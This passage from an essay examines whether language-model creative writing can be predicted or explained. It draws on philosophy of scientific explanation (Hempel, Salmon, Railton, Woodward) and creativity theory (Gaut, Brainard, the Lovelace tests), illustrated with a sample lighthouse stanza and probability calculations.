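One likely reason for the difference is that medical answers are more sensitive to details. If a user who has chest pains during exercise adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the advice may change from warming up properly to stopping the supplement. The method also worked less well on medical text. GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the summary explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones, and only 52 of the 90 new medical questions contained every required unit. To check the scoring, the researchers showed the model its original explanation while it wrote the new outputs, and precision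 rose to 1.00. They conclude that the medical scores were low because the model didn't follow its own explanations.

Neither task is creative, so the results can't show how well explanations predict fiction, and the method would need changes before it could test that. A news article already contains the events its summary might mention, whereas a one-line request for a lighthouse story contains almost nothing that will later appear in the story. The medical version is a partial model, because the researchers looked for the patient's details in the question and for the suggested actions in the answer. For fiction, they could look for a child narrator in the request and for a drowning in the story.

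### Knowing the result but not the steps

People can often predict an outcome without knowing the steps that will lead to it. In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict the turns but can confidently predict that they will reach the airport, because the friend wants to get there and knows the way.

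Yudkowsky's other example is Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to predict Kasparov's moves, and he would guess the same moves for an ordinary grandmaster, since in both cases he can only look for the best move himself. His belief that Kasparov is the better player still has content, because he gives a higher probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won. That prediction covers a vast number of positions, but it would be wrong if the game ended in any of the vast number of others.

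An observer can make the same forecasts of two players' moves and still expect different results. Arbital describes an imaginary program that picks each chess move at random, using the probabilities that an observer would give to the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue. The observer has the same expectations of the program as of Deep Blue at every turn, but expects the game to end very differently, because random choices will sooner or later produce a blunder. This can happen only because the observer lacks the computing power to work out everything that the move-by-move probabilities imply.

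Something similar may be true of stories. A reader might predict the next word equally well for a model that keeps track of its plot and for one that loses it, but expect only the first model's last paragraph to be consistent with an earlier event, such as a brother taking the boat. A test of structure can therefore detect knowledge the reader has about the model that a word-by-word test would miss.

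Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that results can be predictable where no skill is involved. A pinball, for example, ends up in the hole whichever way it bounces. In *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, a commenter pointed out that a long run of fair coin tosses will be close to half heads, although nobody can predict any single toss. Another reader compared the driver with a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20°C by switching the heating on and off at times nobody can foresee. Someone replied that the probabilities of the individual bounces are enough to predict where the pinball goes, while predicting Kasparov's win also requires knowing that he is trying to win.

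A correct forecast of a story's ending doesn't show why the ending is predictable. If a story ends in a drowning, the model may have represented the drowning before it wrote the first sentence, or each sad sentence may simply have made another more likely. To find out which, researchers have to look inside the model, for example with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a later choice from the model's internal activity.

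The comparison with Kasparov is also imperfect because his moves and a model's words are hard to predict for different reasons. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the creative unpredictability of an intelligent agent is unlike the noise of a random number generator. A language model's text certainly contains that kind of noise, from random sampling. A stronger chess player can hope to foresee more of Kasparov's moves, but understanding a model better can't make the sampler's draws predictable.

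A whole can also be easier to predict than its parts, because averages vary less than single cases. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) described this as a paradox. A model's average loss in predicting text fell along a smooth curve as developers increased its size, training data and computing power, so they could forecast the loss before training. Particular abilities were much harder to forecast. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, a version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80% right.

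Particular outputs were also hard to predict. When the researchers asked an AI assistant to tell them something offensive, it listed offences by other AI systems and got some of the facts wrong. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. The comparison gives some support to predicting distributions. But their smooth curves describe averages over an enormous range of text, and a developer could forecast such an average precisely and still not know how often the brother drowns.

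### Constraints that are nearly always met

The main objection to looser targets is that they make success too easy. Nearly every story from any model meets the constraint "The story will have a character", so anyone can predict it and hardly ever be wrong. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* described the extreme case, in which a person who is 99.9999% sure that an outcome will belong to a class containing 99.9999% of all possible states knows nothing about the outcome.

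Knowing a model's aim doesn't always help. Yudkowsky's argument works best when the forecaster knows what the agent is trying to achieve, and a request for creative writing supplies that aim. If the request is for a sonnet about a lighthouse, the forecaster can expect any capable model to write one. This prediction distinguishes a capable model from a weak one, just as predicting a win distinguishes Kasparov from a weaker player. But it doesn't distinguish one capable model from another, or cover anything the request didn't specify.

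Defenders of looser targets can require, as strict defenders do, that an explanation lower the log loss of the person who receives it. Suppose someone who has read only the request gives a 95% probability that the sea will appear in the story, and the model mentions the sea in 99% of its stories. Learning the true figure reduces this person's expected loss by only 0.04 bits. Suppose the same person gives a 10% probability that the keeper will be a widower, and the model makes him one 80% of the time. Learning this reduces the expected loss by almost 2 bits, about fifty times as much, even though the prediction will fail more often. Being told that the story will have a character reduces it by practically nothing, because the person was already almost certain of it.

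The person who supplies the baseline has to see the prompt. Predicting that a story will never use the letter "e" would be very surprising after an ordinary request, but obvious if the request forbids the letter. An observer learns little about the model from a rhyme scheme that the user specified, but may learn a good deal from one that the model regularly adopts without being asked.

The measured gain therefore depends on whose guess is used as the baseline. For the time metaphors, knowing the true shares improves on a uniform guess over the eleven vehicles by 2.5 bits. But a uniform guess is a poor stand-in for an informed outsider's, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, as Schaeffer and colleagues note. Someone who had never used a language model might give river 50% and spread the rest evenly over the other ten vehicles. Their expected loss would be 1.50 bits,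 and they could gain at most 0.54 bits from learning the true shares. Nobody knows what a typical outsider would say. The researchers collected answers from people online in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them and didn't use the results.

Limpijankit and colleagues report no such baseline, which makes their precision scores hard to interpret. For summaries, they told the models to give only abstract explanations and threatened a heavy penalty for revealing any details of the article. One sample explanation in the prompt is to start with the subject's key decision or action and later outline the major outcomes. Most competent summaries do this anyway, so an observer might have expected it without reading any explanation. Their measure of generality doesn't correct for this. The explanation "the summary will mention the main event" applies to nearly every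 article and is nearly always right, so it would score well on both generality and precision.

The medical explanations may even be more informative despite their lower scores, but we can't tell without a baseline. Suppose an observer would give a particular piece of medical advice a probability of 5% without an explanation, and that it appears 51% of the time when an explanation predicts it. The observer gains about 1.2 bits of information from learning this. If the observer already expects a summary to mention the key event 85% of the time, learning that the true figure is 89% adds only 0.01 bits. The 5% and 85% baselines are invented, but researchers could measure real ones by asking people to list what they expect before they see an explanation. They could also check how often the units of an explanation appear in another model's outputs for the same input.

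Baselines don't help if the forecaster chooses the constraint after seeing the text. Any finished story belongs to some very unlikely set, such as the stories that mention stairs, a timer and a retired keeper, so the forecaster has to state the constraint in advance. Scorers also have to avoid counting the same information twice. If an explanation predicts that the keeper is a widower and that he lives alone, the second prediction should get credit only for the information it adds to the first.

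### What remains after the structure

Even an informative prediction of structure can leave most of a text unexplained. The ground of a metaphor is what it asserts about its subject, for instance that no moment can be kept. Schaeffer and colleagues found 49 different grounds among the answers that compared time to a river. These were as varied as about 15 equally common grounds, and choosing one of 15 carries 3.9 bits. The answers, including menus, made four assertions each on average. The assertions in an answer may depend on one another, so we can't simply add up their bits. But once a forecaster knows that the answer will be about a river, the remaining uncertainty is probably several times larger than the 0.96 bits that the choice of vehicle carried, even without counting the wording.

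A forecaster who correctly predicted twenty independent yes-or-no choices in the lighthouse story, each as uncertain as a coin toss, would still leave about 240 of the 260 bits unexplained.

Defenders of this view can answer that bits don't measure importance. A drowning affects everything a reader takes from the story, while the choice between "lamp" and "light" may affect nothing. This seems right, but then we can't use log loss to decide which features of a story an explanation ought to predict. Somebody has to choose them, and people who care about different things in fiction will choose differently. A poet, for example, might care more about whether the model wrote "lamp" or "light" than about who drowned.

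Log loss can at least show where an explanation stops helping. The total loss on a text is the sum of the losses at successive stages, so researchers could score a forecaster on the vehicle, then on the ground once the forecaster knows the vehicle, and then on the wording once it knows both. Each stage would have its own baseline and floor. An explanation might reduce the forecaster's loss to the floor on the vehicle without reducing it on the ground. A reader who liked one of the river metaphors probably liked it for what it conveyed about the river, which such an explanation would not cover.

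## The view that a creative text can be explained without being predicted

People usually read a story before they ask why it ends as it does. By then they have no use for a forecast of the ending, and a good answer may mention things that nobody could have known beforehand. Some people conclude that a creative text can be explained even if nobody could have predicted it. They therefore reject the claim that creativity defies all explanation.

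For decades before language models existed, philosophers of science argued about whether something can be explained without being predicted. They mostly used examples from biology, medicine and physics. Their arguments about chance events apply quite directly to a text that a sampler has drawn at random.

### The symmetry thesis

When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops for a moment and then rises. The glass warms and expands first, which gives the mercury more room. The mercury then warms and expands more than the glass. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, used this case to illustrate their view that an explanation is an argument from general laws and particular facts. Here the laws are about heat and expansion, and the facts are about this thermometer. The conclusion that the mercury drops and then rises follows logically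 from these premises.

Anyone who had the same premises before the thermometer was plunged into hot water could have deduced what the mercury would do. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether people give the argument before or after the event. In their view, an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had thought of it in time could have used it to predict the event. This became known as the symmetry thesis.

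Everyday explanations seldom meet this standard. People say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone. Hempel and Oppenheim regarded such explanations as incomplete, including a critic's explanation that traces the peculiarities of an artist's work to a neurosis. The neurosis may be a significant clue, but it doesn't generally give enough information to predict the peculiarities, so the explanation at best indicates a correlation and a direction for further research.

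Some good predictions don't explain what they predict, so half of the thesis that explanation and prediction have the same form is easy to refute. A sudden fall in a barometer is a reliable sign of a storm but doesn't explain it. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, credits this example to the philosopher Michael Scriven. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, adds that even the fall in air pressure explains the storm poorly without an account of how low pressure produces bad weather. Hempel himself, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), wrote that curiosity motivates science, as does the practical wish to foresee and control events. The other half of the thesis, that every good explanation could have been a prediction, is harder to settle.

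### Events that people explain only afterwards

Scriven argued in 1959 that evolutionary biologists explain many things they could not have predicted. Suppose a flood covers an island and the only lizard species to survive is one that can swim. Its ability to swim explains why it survived. But a biologist who knew everything about the lizards would have had no reason to expect that species to outlast the others without knowing that a flood was coming, and a drought might have favoured a different one. Historians are often in the same position, for instance when they explain a government's fall by a scandal that nobody foresaw.

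A defender of the symmetry thesis has a good reply to these cases. Hempel and Oppenheim required only that the explanation would have supported a prediction if it had been available in time. Anyone who had known about the flood could have predicted that the swimmers would do best.

Scriven's example of paresis, a brain disease, is harder to answer. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, but most of them never do. *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation* (Woodward, 2025) uses a probability of 25% for illustration. A doctor who knows that a patient has untreated syphilis should therefore predict that he will not develop paresis. Yet if he does develop it, the syphilis seems to explain why.

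The defender can still argue that some unknown factor must distinguish the patients who develop paresis from those who don't, and that the explanation is incomplete until researchers find it. This is reasonable for a disease, but for a sampled text there may be nothing left to find except the random draws.

Scientific practice also counts against a strict requirement of prediction. In *Prediction and explanation in historical natural science*, Cleland argues that scientists often accept hypotheses about particular past events without any successful prediction, and rarely reject them because a prediction failed. Their predictions are typically too vague to settle much. Cleland was replying to critics who think prediction plays a much more central role in this work. But if she is right, requiring prediction would mean rejecting a good deal of respectable science.

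### A last line with a 2% chance

Suppose a model writes this stanza about the retired keeper:

> The lamp has learned to light itself.
> He climbs the stairs at ten
> to watch it turn, and wish it well,
> and then climbs down again.

Suppose also that, after the first three lines, the model gave the words of the last line, "and then climbs down again", probabilities of 1/2, 1/5, 1/4, 4/5 and almost 1, each based on the words before it. The whole line therefore had a probability of about 2%.

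Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, extended his account to cases where the laws give only probabilities. In one example, the premises are that a patient with a streptococcus infection took penicillin and that almost all such infections clear up quickly after penicillin. These premises no longer entail the patient's recovery, but they make it highly probable. Hempel required high probability because he thought an explanation should show that the event was to be expected.

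This rule implies that nobody can explain why the model wrote the last line of the stanza. If every other possible last line also had a chance of 2% or less, nobody could have explained any line the model might have written, although it had to write one. The rule still allows explanations of less specific facts. If 95% of the model's last lines rhyme with "ten", people can explain why this one does.

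Railton makes the same objection using a wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black stop. Under Hempel's rule, people can explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black. They also can't explain why it stopped on any particular red stop, since each is as improbable as the black one.

Several philosophers replied that a person who understands a chance process understands its improbable results as well as its probable ones. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, whatever explains heads on one toss explains tails on another. Jeffrey (1969), in *Statistical Explanation vs. Statistical Inference*, held that people in such a case understand the process, and that the explanation doesn't depend on the result. He made an exception for results so probable that people can safely treat them as certain, but Railton saw no good reason for the exception.

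Salmon argued that a high probability isn't enough for an explanation either. Almost all colds clear up within a week whether or not the patient takes vitamin C, so taking it doesn't explain the recovery. He thought an explanation has to cite relevant facts, meaning facts that change the probability of the event. Untreated syphilis is relevant to paresis because it makes paresis much more likely than it is in the general population, though still unlikely.

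He also proposed a measure of how much there is for such facts to explain. Take a group of cases in which an event has an overall probability p. Sort the cases into classes, so that nothing further about a case would change the probability of the event within its class. If pᵢ is the probability for the class to which case i belongs, then:

degree of inhomogeneity = 4 × the average of (p − pᵢ)²

Suppose the brother drowns in half of a model's lighthouse stories, and a child narrates half of the stories and an adult the rest. If he always drowns when a child narrates and never when an adult does, every difference is 0.5 and the degree is 1, the maximum. If he drowns in 60% of the stories a child narrates and 40% of those an adult narrates, the degree is only 0.04, so the narrator explains little of the variation. But if nothing else makes any difference, Salmon would still count the narrator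 and these probabilities as the full explanation of a drowning in a story with an adult narrator, even though its probability was 40%. Salmon later wrote that high probability has no particular virtue and that the important thing is to get the objective probabilities right.

Mellor disagreed with Jeffrey and Salmon in a 1976 reply, holding that the only point of raising an event's probability is to help make it high. Smoking makes cancer more probable, but on his view a smoker's cancer still lacks a good explanation if its probability is below one half. He would presumably say the same about the last line of the stanza.

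Railton gave the most detailed account of how to explain an improbable event. His example is an atom of uranium-238 that emits an alpha particle during a particular brief interval. Such atoms last 6.5 billion years on average, so the chance of decay in that interval was tiny. Under classical physics the particle could not have escaped, because it faces a barrier nearly six times as high as its energy. Quantum mechanics gives it a small probability of getting through. Railton's explanation derives that probability from the theory, applies it to this atom, and then adds that the atom did decay. It gives no reason to have expected the decay. It explains how the decay was possible and how improbable it was, and Railton thinks there is nothing more to explain.

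An explanation of the stanza that follows this pattern would describe how the model computes, from the first three lines, a 2% probability for the fourth, and then add that the sampler drew that line. The same explanation, with 40% in place of 2%, would work for a last line that had a 40% chance.

Railton, however, applies his account only to processes that are truly a matter of chance. About 99% of people with glandular fever have swollen lymph glands. If some hidden condition settles which patients will be the exceptions, he says, then the 99% is only a measure of how often swelling occurs and can't explain any patient's swelling. A sampler that computes its random numbers from a seed seems to be in this position, because the prompt, weights, settings and seed together determine the last line. On a strict reading of Railton, an explanation of that line must cite all four. Such an explanation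 satisfies the symmetry thesis, since it allows an exact replay, but it doesn't teach anyone anything about poetry.

Anyone applying his account to language models must therefore extend it. They could argue that the seed has nothing to do with the poem, because changing it changes which line appears but not how the model handles lamps, stairs and rhymes. This seems a sensible reason to treat the draws as chance, though philosophers dispute whether deterministic processes such as coin tosses have objective probabilities.

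Woodward rejects this way of explaining single events, though he acknowledges that most philosophers who have written on the question disagree with him. He thinks that quantum mechanics explains why an atom has a certain chance of decaying, but not why it decayed. If the last line's probability had been 5% instead of 2%, the model still might or might not have written it, so the 2% didn't make the difference between writing the line and not writing it. The same 2% would also have to explain why the line didn't appear in the other 98% of samples. Salmon accepted that the same circumstances can explain an event on one occasion and its absence on another, but Woodward finds this unacceptable.

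He also points out that the dispute makes no difference to how anyone should judge a theory. If improbable events can be explained as well as probable ones, then both sides ask only whether the theory's probabilities are accurate and what they depend on. A researcher who claims to have explained the last line as a 2% event has to show that 2% is the right figure, perhaps by having the model finish the stanza a thousand times. A forecaster of the output distribution has to pass the same test, so the researcher must still predict how often the line will appear, even without predicting the line in any single attempt.

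### Why this ending rather than that one

People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened rather than a particular alternative. Philosophers call the answer a contrastive explanation. Untreated syphilis explains why one man developed paresis when his neighbour, who never had syphilis, did not, but it doesn't explain why he developed it when another man with untreated syphilis did not. People may disagree about Scriven's example partly because they have different comparisons in mind.

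A reader might ask why the stanza's last line is "and then climbs down again" rather than "and then climbs down to sleep". The reason is that "again" rhymes with "ten". If the model gave the first line a 2% chance and the second 0.01%, the rhyme may account for the first being 200 times as likely, even though both were improbable. A contrastive explanation therefore only has to identify something that favoured an event over the alternative, even if the event was still improbable.

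The reader might instead ask why the line wasn't "the way he did back then". The rhyme doesn't explain this, because both lines rhyme. If the model gave each line a 2% chance, the only answer is that the sampler happened to draw one of them, and any deeper reason would be made up.

### What a critic explains

A critic might say that the last line returns the keeper to where he started, so that his evening is circular, like the lamp's rotation. Wishing the lamp well makes it resemble a grown child who no longer needs him, and "again" suggests that he will climb the stairs tomorrow. This reading helps a reader see how the parts fit together, but it doesn't imply that anyone could have predicted the line. If the stanza had ended "the way he did back then", the critic could have praised it for turning the climb into a memory.

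The critic has explained why the line works in the stanza, but not why the model wrote it. The circular movement might be an accident. To show that it wasn't, someone would need evidence that the model responds to this kind of fit, for example that it produces the line more often when the lamp turns than when it merely shines. A critic who talks only about the poem doesn't need this evidence, but without it the criticism doesn't support a claim to understand the model.

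### The objection from hindsight

People who know how a story ended can nearly always find earlier details that seem to lead there. Salmon gives an example from Chinese folklore, in which people bang pots and pans during an eclipse of the moon and then credit the noise with bringing the moon back. Their explanation fits every eclipse at which they tried it, because the moon always returns. A fluent critic who can justify either of two last lines may be doing something similar. The critic's explanation may be persuasive, but Chen and colleagues found that plausibility is a poor guide to how well an explanation predicts.

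One reply comes from Woodward, who holds that an explanation must identify something the event depended on. Anyone who offers an explanation is therefore committed to a claim about what would have happened if that thing had been different. The noise doesn't meet this requirement, because the moon would have reappeared in silence. Syphilis does, because the patient would not have developed paresis without it. This doesn't imply that everyone with syphilis develops paresis, and syphilis doesn't explain why another patient who had it did not.

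If the model wrote "again" because the second line ends in "ten", it would not have ended with "again" had the second line been "He climbs the stairs at eight". A researcher can test this by changing the line and sampling many new last lines. If 30% of them end in "again" after "ten" and almost none do after "eight", the result supports the explanation. If 30% do in both cases, the rhyme did not affect how often the model chose "again". Researchers can also intervene on a rhyme word inside the model instead of changing the prompt.

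Explanations that appeal to a theme are harder to test. Suppose someone says that the brother drowns because the story is about the harm that waiting can do. A researcher could ask for stories in which waiting turns out well, and might find that he drowns in only 20% of them, down from 90%. This would show that the theme affects how often he drowns. But he sometimes drowns without it, so nobody could be sure that the theme was responsible in any one story. Woodward says the same of an imaginary version of the paresis case, in which another cause gives a patient a 10% chance of the disease and syphilis raises it to 35%. If a patient with syphilis develops paresis, we can't conclude that syphilis was the cause.

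Rerunning the model with the same seed and an altered prompt doesn't fully solve this problem. Samplers commonly lay the tokens' probabilities end to end, draw a number between 0 and 1, and choose the token whose stretch contains that number. Listing the tokens in a different order would leave every probability the same, but the same number could select a different token. The result of a single rerun therefore depends partly on the arbitrary order of the tokens. Many runs give a more reliable answer, but it is about how often the brother drowns.

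This reply to the hindsight objection still relies on prediction, because a claim about what the model would have written after "eight" is a prediction until someone runs the test. Researchers use this kind of prediction to measure simulatability in counterfactual tests. Those who explain texts after the fact need some prediction to distinguish their explanations from inventions.

They still need much less prediction than the symmetry thesis requires. Hempel and Oppenheim wanted an explanation to be able to predict the event itself. The explanation from rhyme predicts only that "again" will become rare when "ten" is removed. It needn't predict that the model would write "again" in the first place, or what the model will write instead. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, Douglas defends a position between the two extremes. She doesn't want to revive the symmetry thesis, but she thinks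 that philosophers have neglected prediction and that an explanation is a tool for generating new predictions.

A biologist can't rerun history without a particular flood, but anyone with access to a model can change a prompt and sample again within minutes. Vague explanations are therefore harder to excuse for a model's text than for the history of life. The critic's claims can also be tested, though on readers rather than the model. If the last line matters because it completes a circle, readers should be less likely to notice a circle when that line is replaced with "the way he did back then".

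## The view that successful prediction counts against creativity

A reader who guesses after two paragraphs that the brother will drown may be disappointed when he does, and may decide that the model did nothing creative because it only wrote what somebody had foreseen. Deflation is the inference from "someone predicted it" to "it was not creative". Disappointment alone is weak support for this inference, since people also enjoy tragedies whose endings they know. But several philosophers have argued that creativity excludes some kind of predictability, and sceptics about computers have made related arguments since the 1840s.

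### Novelty that nothing before it explains

The philosopher Carl Hausman took the most extreme position. According to Stokes and Paul's *Naturalistic Approaches to Creativity*, he held that a creative product must be "genuinely novel", meaning that nobody could have used earlier events to predict or explain it, even in principle. He thought that explaining everything by its causes leads people to deny that anything is new.

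On this view, the lighthouse story isn't creative, even if nobody actually predicted it, because someone could in principle have done so. The prompt, weights, settings and seed together fix every word. If human brains also follow causal laws, every poem a person has written was predictable in principle too. Hausman would have to conclude either that nobody is creative or that creative people are exempt from those laws. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner replies that creativity excludes only certain kinds of cause, such as copying.

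Hausman's condition also gives odd results when the source of randomness changes. Suppose an engineer replaces the model's pseudo-random number generator with a device that measures radioactive decay. On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, nobody could then predict the story, even in principle. If the model computed the same probabilities and happened to write the same story with both, Hausman's condition would rule out the story as creative when it came from the pseudo-random generator but not when it came from the device. He could answer that unpredictability is necessary for creativity but not sufficient. Even so, the source of the random numbers seems irrelevant to whether the story is creative.

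Erinakis (2020), in *What Makes Free Will Free*, makes a narrower claim. He argues against John Stuart Mill, who held that anyone who knew a person's character, motives and circumstances thoroughly could predict their conduct as reliably as a physical event. Erinakis accepts that this may be true of most of what people do, but he makes an exception for acts that nobody has ever performed or imagined, because he thinks people can't predict what they can't imagine. His main example is the first truly abstract painter. He says her contemporaries could never have predicted that she would abandon all known forms, even if they had known everything about her life and motives.

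Erinakis also thinks that people can't be free if others can predict what they will do. A person could learn what others predict about her, and someone who already knows exactly what she will do is no longer choosing freely. She might also change her mind once she hears the prediction. He attributes creative acts to the agent, who acts as an "undetermined cause", and doesn't regard them as random. This exception to predictability covers only the first act of its kind, because once somebody has painted abstractly, forecasters can include abstraction among the possibilities.

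This argument works against forecasters who have to think of each possibility themselves, but a forecaster can also run a copy of the language model. The copy gives a probability even to texts that no person has thought of, and with the same random seed it produces the exact text. Erinakis could reply that the copy's text is then the first occurrence, which nobody predicted. That reply would save his claim only by treating the forecast as an act of creation.

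It is also unclear how much novelty he requires. He says an act need only be new in history to the slightest degree. Almost any 200-word story is new in its exact wording, so nearly every story qualifies if new wording is enough. Hardly any story by a person or a model would qualify if it had to introduce something as new as abstract painting once was.

### What the creator doesn't know in advance

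Other philosophers focus on what creators themselves can foresee. According to Berys Gaut's ignorance principle, which Brainard quotes and endorses in *What is Creativity?*, people who are creative in producing something can't know precisely beforehand both what they are aiming at and how they will achieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Gaut means to exclude an "exact plan", such as a mechanical procedure that specifies the outcome and steps precisely. Kronfeldner argues similarly that a creator who could foresee the finished idea at the outset wouldn't need any further process to reach it.

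The principle allows a good deal of planning. A poet may plan a sonnet about a lighthouse that ends with "again" without knowing what the other lines will say, so her plan isn't exact.

Gaut's principle also doesn't limit what anyone else can foresee. Brainard describes a child who has been reading the jokes on ice-lolly sticks and makes up a new one: "Why did the baseball player go to jail? He stole second base." The joke is old, and a parent who knew it could have supplied the punchline after hearing the question. Brainard still counts the child's joke as creative, because the child thought of it independently and hadn't heard it before. The parent's prediction wouldn't violate Gaut's principle, because the child didn't have the parent's knowledge of the joke.

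An outsider's prediction would count against creativity if the creator saw it before starting work. A poet who was given a forecast of her finished sonnet and wrote it out would only be copying. If the forecaster kept it from her, she would still have to compose every line herself. To use Gaut's principle against a predicted text, one must therefore show that the writer, and not only the forecaster, knew beforehand what the text would say.

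Brainard's own account supports deflation better. She defines creativity as a kind of successful exploration, and holds that people who closely follow a map, script or recipe aren't exploring. A creative process must therefore be non-formulaic, though this is a matter of degree. A cook who tries a few changes to a recipe is more creative than one who follows it exactly. She borrows from Gaut the contrast between Deep Blue, which mechanically surveyed the possible moves and chose the one with the highest expected value, and Kasparov, who used no such formula. If someone could predict fifty of a model's endings from the rule "the youngest character drowns", the model would seem to be following a recipe too.

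But a process can be formulaic without being predictable. Deep Blue's engineers knew its procedure but generally had to run the program to find out what it would play. The child's joke was predictable, at least to the parent, although the child followed no formula. On Brainard's account, following a formula counts against creativity, and a successful prediction matters only as evidence of a formula being followed.

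It is hard to say whether a language model follows a formula. It computes every token's probability by fixed arithmetic, which looks as mechanical as Deep Blue's. Yet no step of that arithmetic is an instruction to write that the brother drowns, just as no law of chemistry governing a poet's brain is an instruction to write a sonnet. In a footnote, Brainard doubts that deep-learning systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, follow a prescribed course of action. She thinks current AI models are not fully creative because they lack agency, and she could give the same reason for a model whose writing nobody could predict.

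### Lovelace's objection and the Lovelace test

In 1843, the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "has no pretensions to *originate* anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) quotes her remark as the starting point for later tests of machine creativity. The remark suggests that any credit for the lighthouse story belongs to the people who built and instructed the model.

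The remark fits the Engine better than it fits a language model. Someone who programmed the Engine to calculate a table had to know the steps. Nobody at an AI company knows how to specify, step by step, a story in which the brother drowns. The company designs a training process that sets the model's weights. Alan Turing anticipated machines like this in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes a passage in which he wanted his test to include machines whose builders couldn't satisfactorily describe how they worked, because the method used to build them was largely experimental.

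A defender of Lovelace can reply that the orders are indirect, since everything in the story comes from the training data, the training process and the prompt. That is probably true if "comes from" means that these things, together with the random draws, caused the story. But parents, teachers and books also shape what poets write, so the defender needs to identify another difference between poets and models.

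Turing answered by asking whether a machine could ever "take us by surprise". He said that machines often surprised him, largely because he calculated too hastily to know what to expect. He thought people who denied that machines could surprise anyone were assuming that a person who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Programmers can indeed fail to foresee what their own programs will do, but a pocket calculator can also surprise someone who has multiplied carelessly, and nobody would call it creative. In a Mind Matters interview (2020), the engineer Robert Marks said that surprising results "do not equate to creativity", and the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord agreed.

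Bringsjord had already helped to devise a stricter test. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed that a machine passes only if its human architect cannot account for how it produced its output. As Riedl sets out the conditions, a system designed by a person passes the Lovelace test if and only if:

1. the system produces some output;
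2. it does so through processes it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error;
3. the designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the system produced the output.

The second condition excludes accidents such as a memory fault that changes "survived" to "drowned". Sampling a story seems to satisfy this condition, because the model can repeat the process.

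The third condition is about explanation, so the test supports deflation less than it may appear to. The model fails the test if its designers can explain the drowning afterwards, even if they didn't predict it. If they predicted it simply because they had read fifty similar stories, they haven't explained how the model produced it, so their prediction alone doesn't make the model fail. A prediction would settle the matter only if every good prediction were also an explanation, but a barometer reading can be used to predict a storm without explaining it.

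Riedl reports the objection that no machine could ever pass the test, because anyone with the resources to build a system could also explain its output, given enough time. For a system that learns, they could work out what data would have led to that output. Whether the objection is right depends on what counts as an explanation. If rerunning the model from its seed and listing every calculation counts, no language model can pass. If the designers must explain in terms a person can follow why the model wrote that the brother drowned, many stories would probably pass today, because researchers can't yet give such explanations for most of what models write. The same story might then fail in ten years, after better research, and it would be strange if an unchanged story stopped being creative for that reason.

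Riedl's replacement, the Lovelace 2.0 test, drops the requirement that the work be inexplicable. A judge asks for a type of work that meets certain constraints, such as a teenage romance in which aliens carry off the boy, leaving the girl and a talking cat to save the world. A referee can veto requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. The judge adds constraints one at a time until the system fails. The system's score is the number of constraints at which it failed, averaged over many judges.

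In 2014, Riedl wrote that no existing story generator could pass this test, but a current chat model can easily write the story about the cat. A successful story must contain the aliens, the girl and the cat, so the judge's ability to predict them before reading can't count against the system. Sceptical judges may still be surprised that the system succeeded. However, the work needn't be better than what an unskilled person could produce, so a high score may show more about a system's competence than its creativity.

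### Three meanings of "predictable"

People who call a text predictable may mean that earlier conditions determined it, that someone could have predicted it, or that someone did predict it from a simple rule. Those who argue that predictability counts against creativity often switch between these claims without saying so, although some of the claims support their conclusion much more strongly than others.

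The fact that a text was determined counts very little against its creativity. The prompt, weights, settings and seed determine a good story just as fully as they determine a page on which a model repeats the name of a Mexican university, so determination can't explain why one would be less creative than the other. And if physical laws determine what people do, the same argument would count equally against Shakespeare's creativity.

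Whether someone could have predicted a text depends on who they are and what information they have. Someone with a copy of the model and the seed could predict every word of the lighthouse story, while a reader with neither might know only that the brother usually drowns. If the company published the weights, the story would become easier to predict, but surely not less creative.

The view that successful prediction counts against creativity is most convincing when the prediction comes from a simple rule. Suppose an editor writes down "the youngest character drowns in the last paragraph" before seeing any new stories, and the rule then holds for dozens of new prompts. Anyone following the rule could have chosen the same ending without exploring alternatives. The successful prediction is therefore some evidence that the model's process is formulaic, at least for endings.

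The rule has to be much shorter than the text, since otherwise it could be a copy. It also has to predict more than the request already implies, so predicting that a story will mention the sea doesn't count if the request was for a story about a lighthouse. The rule must also be easy to follow. "She will find the shortest proof" might correctly predict a mathematician's work, but nobody could use that rule to produce the proof without doing the mathematics. Predicting that someone will succeed, without knowing how, gives no reason to think that the work was routine.

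Even a rule that meets these requirements describes what the model does and may not explain how. The model might arrive at the drowning through a different process in each story. There is also the question of whether repeated work is creative. Brainard says that a baker who makes the same cake in the same way every day isn't exercising creativity. A model that nearly always drowns the brother resembles this baker, except that it normally has no access to the other stories it has written. A creative work is usually required to be new to its creator, but this requirement doesn't settle whether the creator is the model as a whole or a single run of it. The fiftieth drowning isn't new to the model as a whole, but it may be new to the run that writes it.

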